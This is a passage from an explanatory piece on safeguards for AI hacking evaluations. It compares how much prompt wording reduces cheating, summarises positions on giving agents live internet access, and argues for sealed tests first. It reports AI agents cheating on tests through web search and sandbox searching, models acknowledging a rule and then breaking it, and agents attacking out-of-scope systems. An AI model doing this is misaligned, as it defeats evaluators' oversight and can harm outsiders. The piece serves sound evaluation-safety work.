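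The prompt should also state which systems the agent may attack. Anthropic now asks evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", which may be false, as it was in Irregular's environments. The instruction not to access the internet still applies if someone has left the network open by mistake.

### How much do prompts change behaviour?

Clear instructions make models much less likely to try to cheat. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks when the prompt did not mention cheating, 18.6% with a short instruction to solve tasks legitimately, and 8.5% with a longer one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure.

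With the stricter instruction, cases of cheating by web search fell from 161 to 25, but cases of looking for answers in the sandbox rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. In seven cases a model mentioned the rule in its reasoning and then broke it.

The researchers found no measurable drop in scores from these prompts, but the stricter one may have reduced some models' scores. Opus 4.8 solved 20 tasks cleanly with the short instruction and 14 with the strict one. That difference is larger than the four tasks the researchers attribute to chance, but with 22 models, one difference this large could still be luck.

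OpenAI saw a larger effect in preliminary experiments on ExploitGym. Using the system prompt and agent software from its commercial products could cut the rate at which agents compromised out-of-scope systems to less than 1% of the original. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the prompt's wording may not explain the whole drop.

Even such a large reduction would not be enough by itself. About 8% of the runs in AISI's July test went out of scope. If a prompt reduced that to a hundredth of that rate, about eight of every 10,000 runs would still go out of scope, and even one could harm somebody. Unlike removing the network connection, an instruction also depends on the agent continuing to follow it over a long run.

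*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Abdelnabi and colleagues add that hacking tests measure an agent's ability to find and exploit weaknesses, so evaluators should expect it to look for them in the test environment too.

### When is live access justified?

| Who | Position on live access | Conditions |
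|---|---|---|
| Irregular | Sometimes critical for a realistic test | Access should be controlled, and the developer should agree to the set-up |
| AISI | Allowed when staff can justify it | Tighter network controls and real-time monitoring |
| Anthropic | None by default, with exceptions for outside tests that need it | The testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope |
| Abdelnabi and colleagues | Tests on live systems are realistic but risky and hard to repeat | They prefer a stable set of tasks plus new ones based on recent flaws and competitions |

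UK AISI has changed its position the most. Open access used to be standard in its cyber testing, but by October it had reconsidered how it designs its evaluations. Irregular still makes the strongest case for open access, but it sells these tests and so has an interest in offering realistic ones.

Other security specialists disagree about how much is left to protect. Federico Charosky, founder of the security company Quorum Cyber, told Bloomberg that models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". He is right, but that doesn't justify exposing more people to the tests. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned that there may be victims nobody knows about.

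Evaluators should start with sealed tests, because a model that passes one without cheating has shown the ability. Its developer can then strengthen the safeguards without putting the model online. A failure is harder to interpret, since the model may have lacked either skill or information. Live access is easiest to justify when a model falls just short of a danger threshold and tests with stored material can't settle whether it has the ability.

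Even then, the agent will often need only to read and download. Some skills, such as deceiving a stranger or getting past a real company's sign-up checks, are hard to test realistically without live access. But testing them live would put outsiders at risk, so evaluators should use volunteers and services whose owners have agreed to take part.
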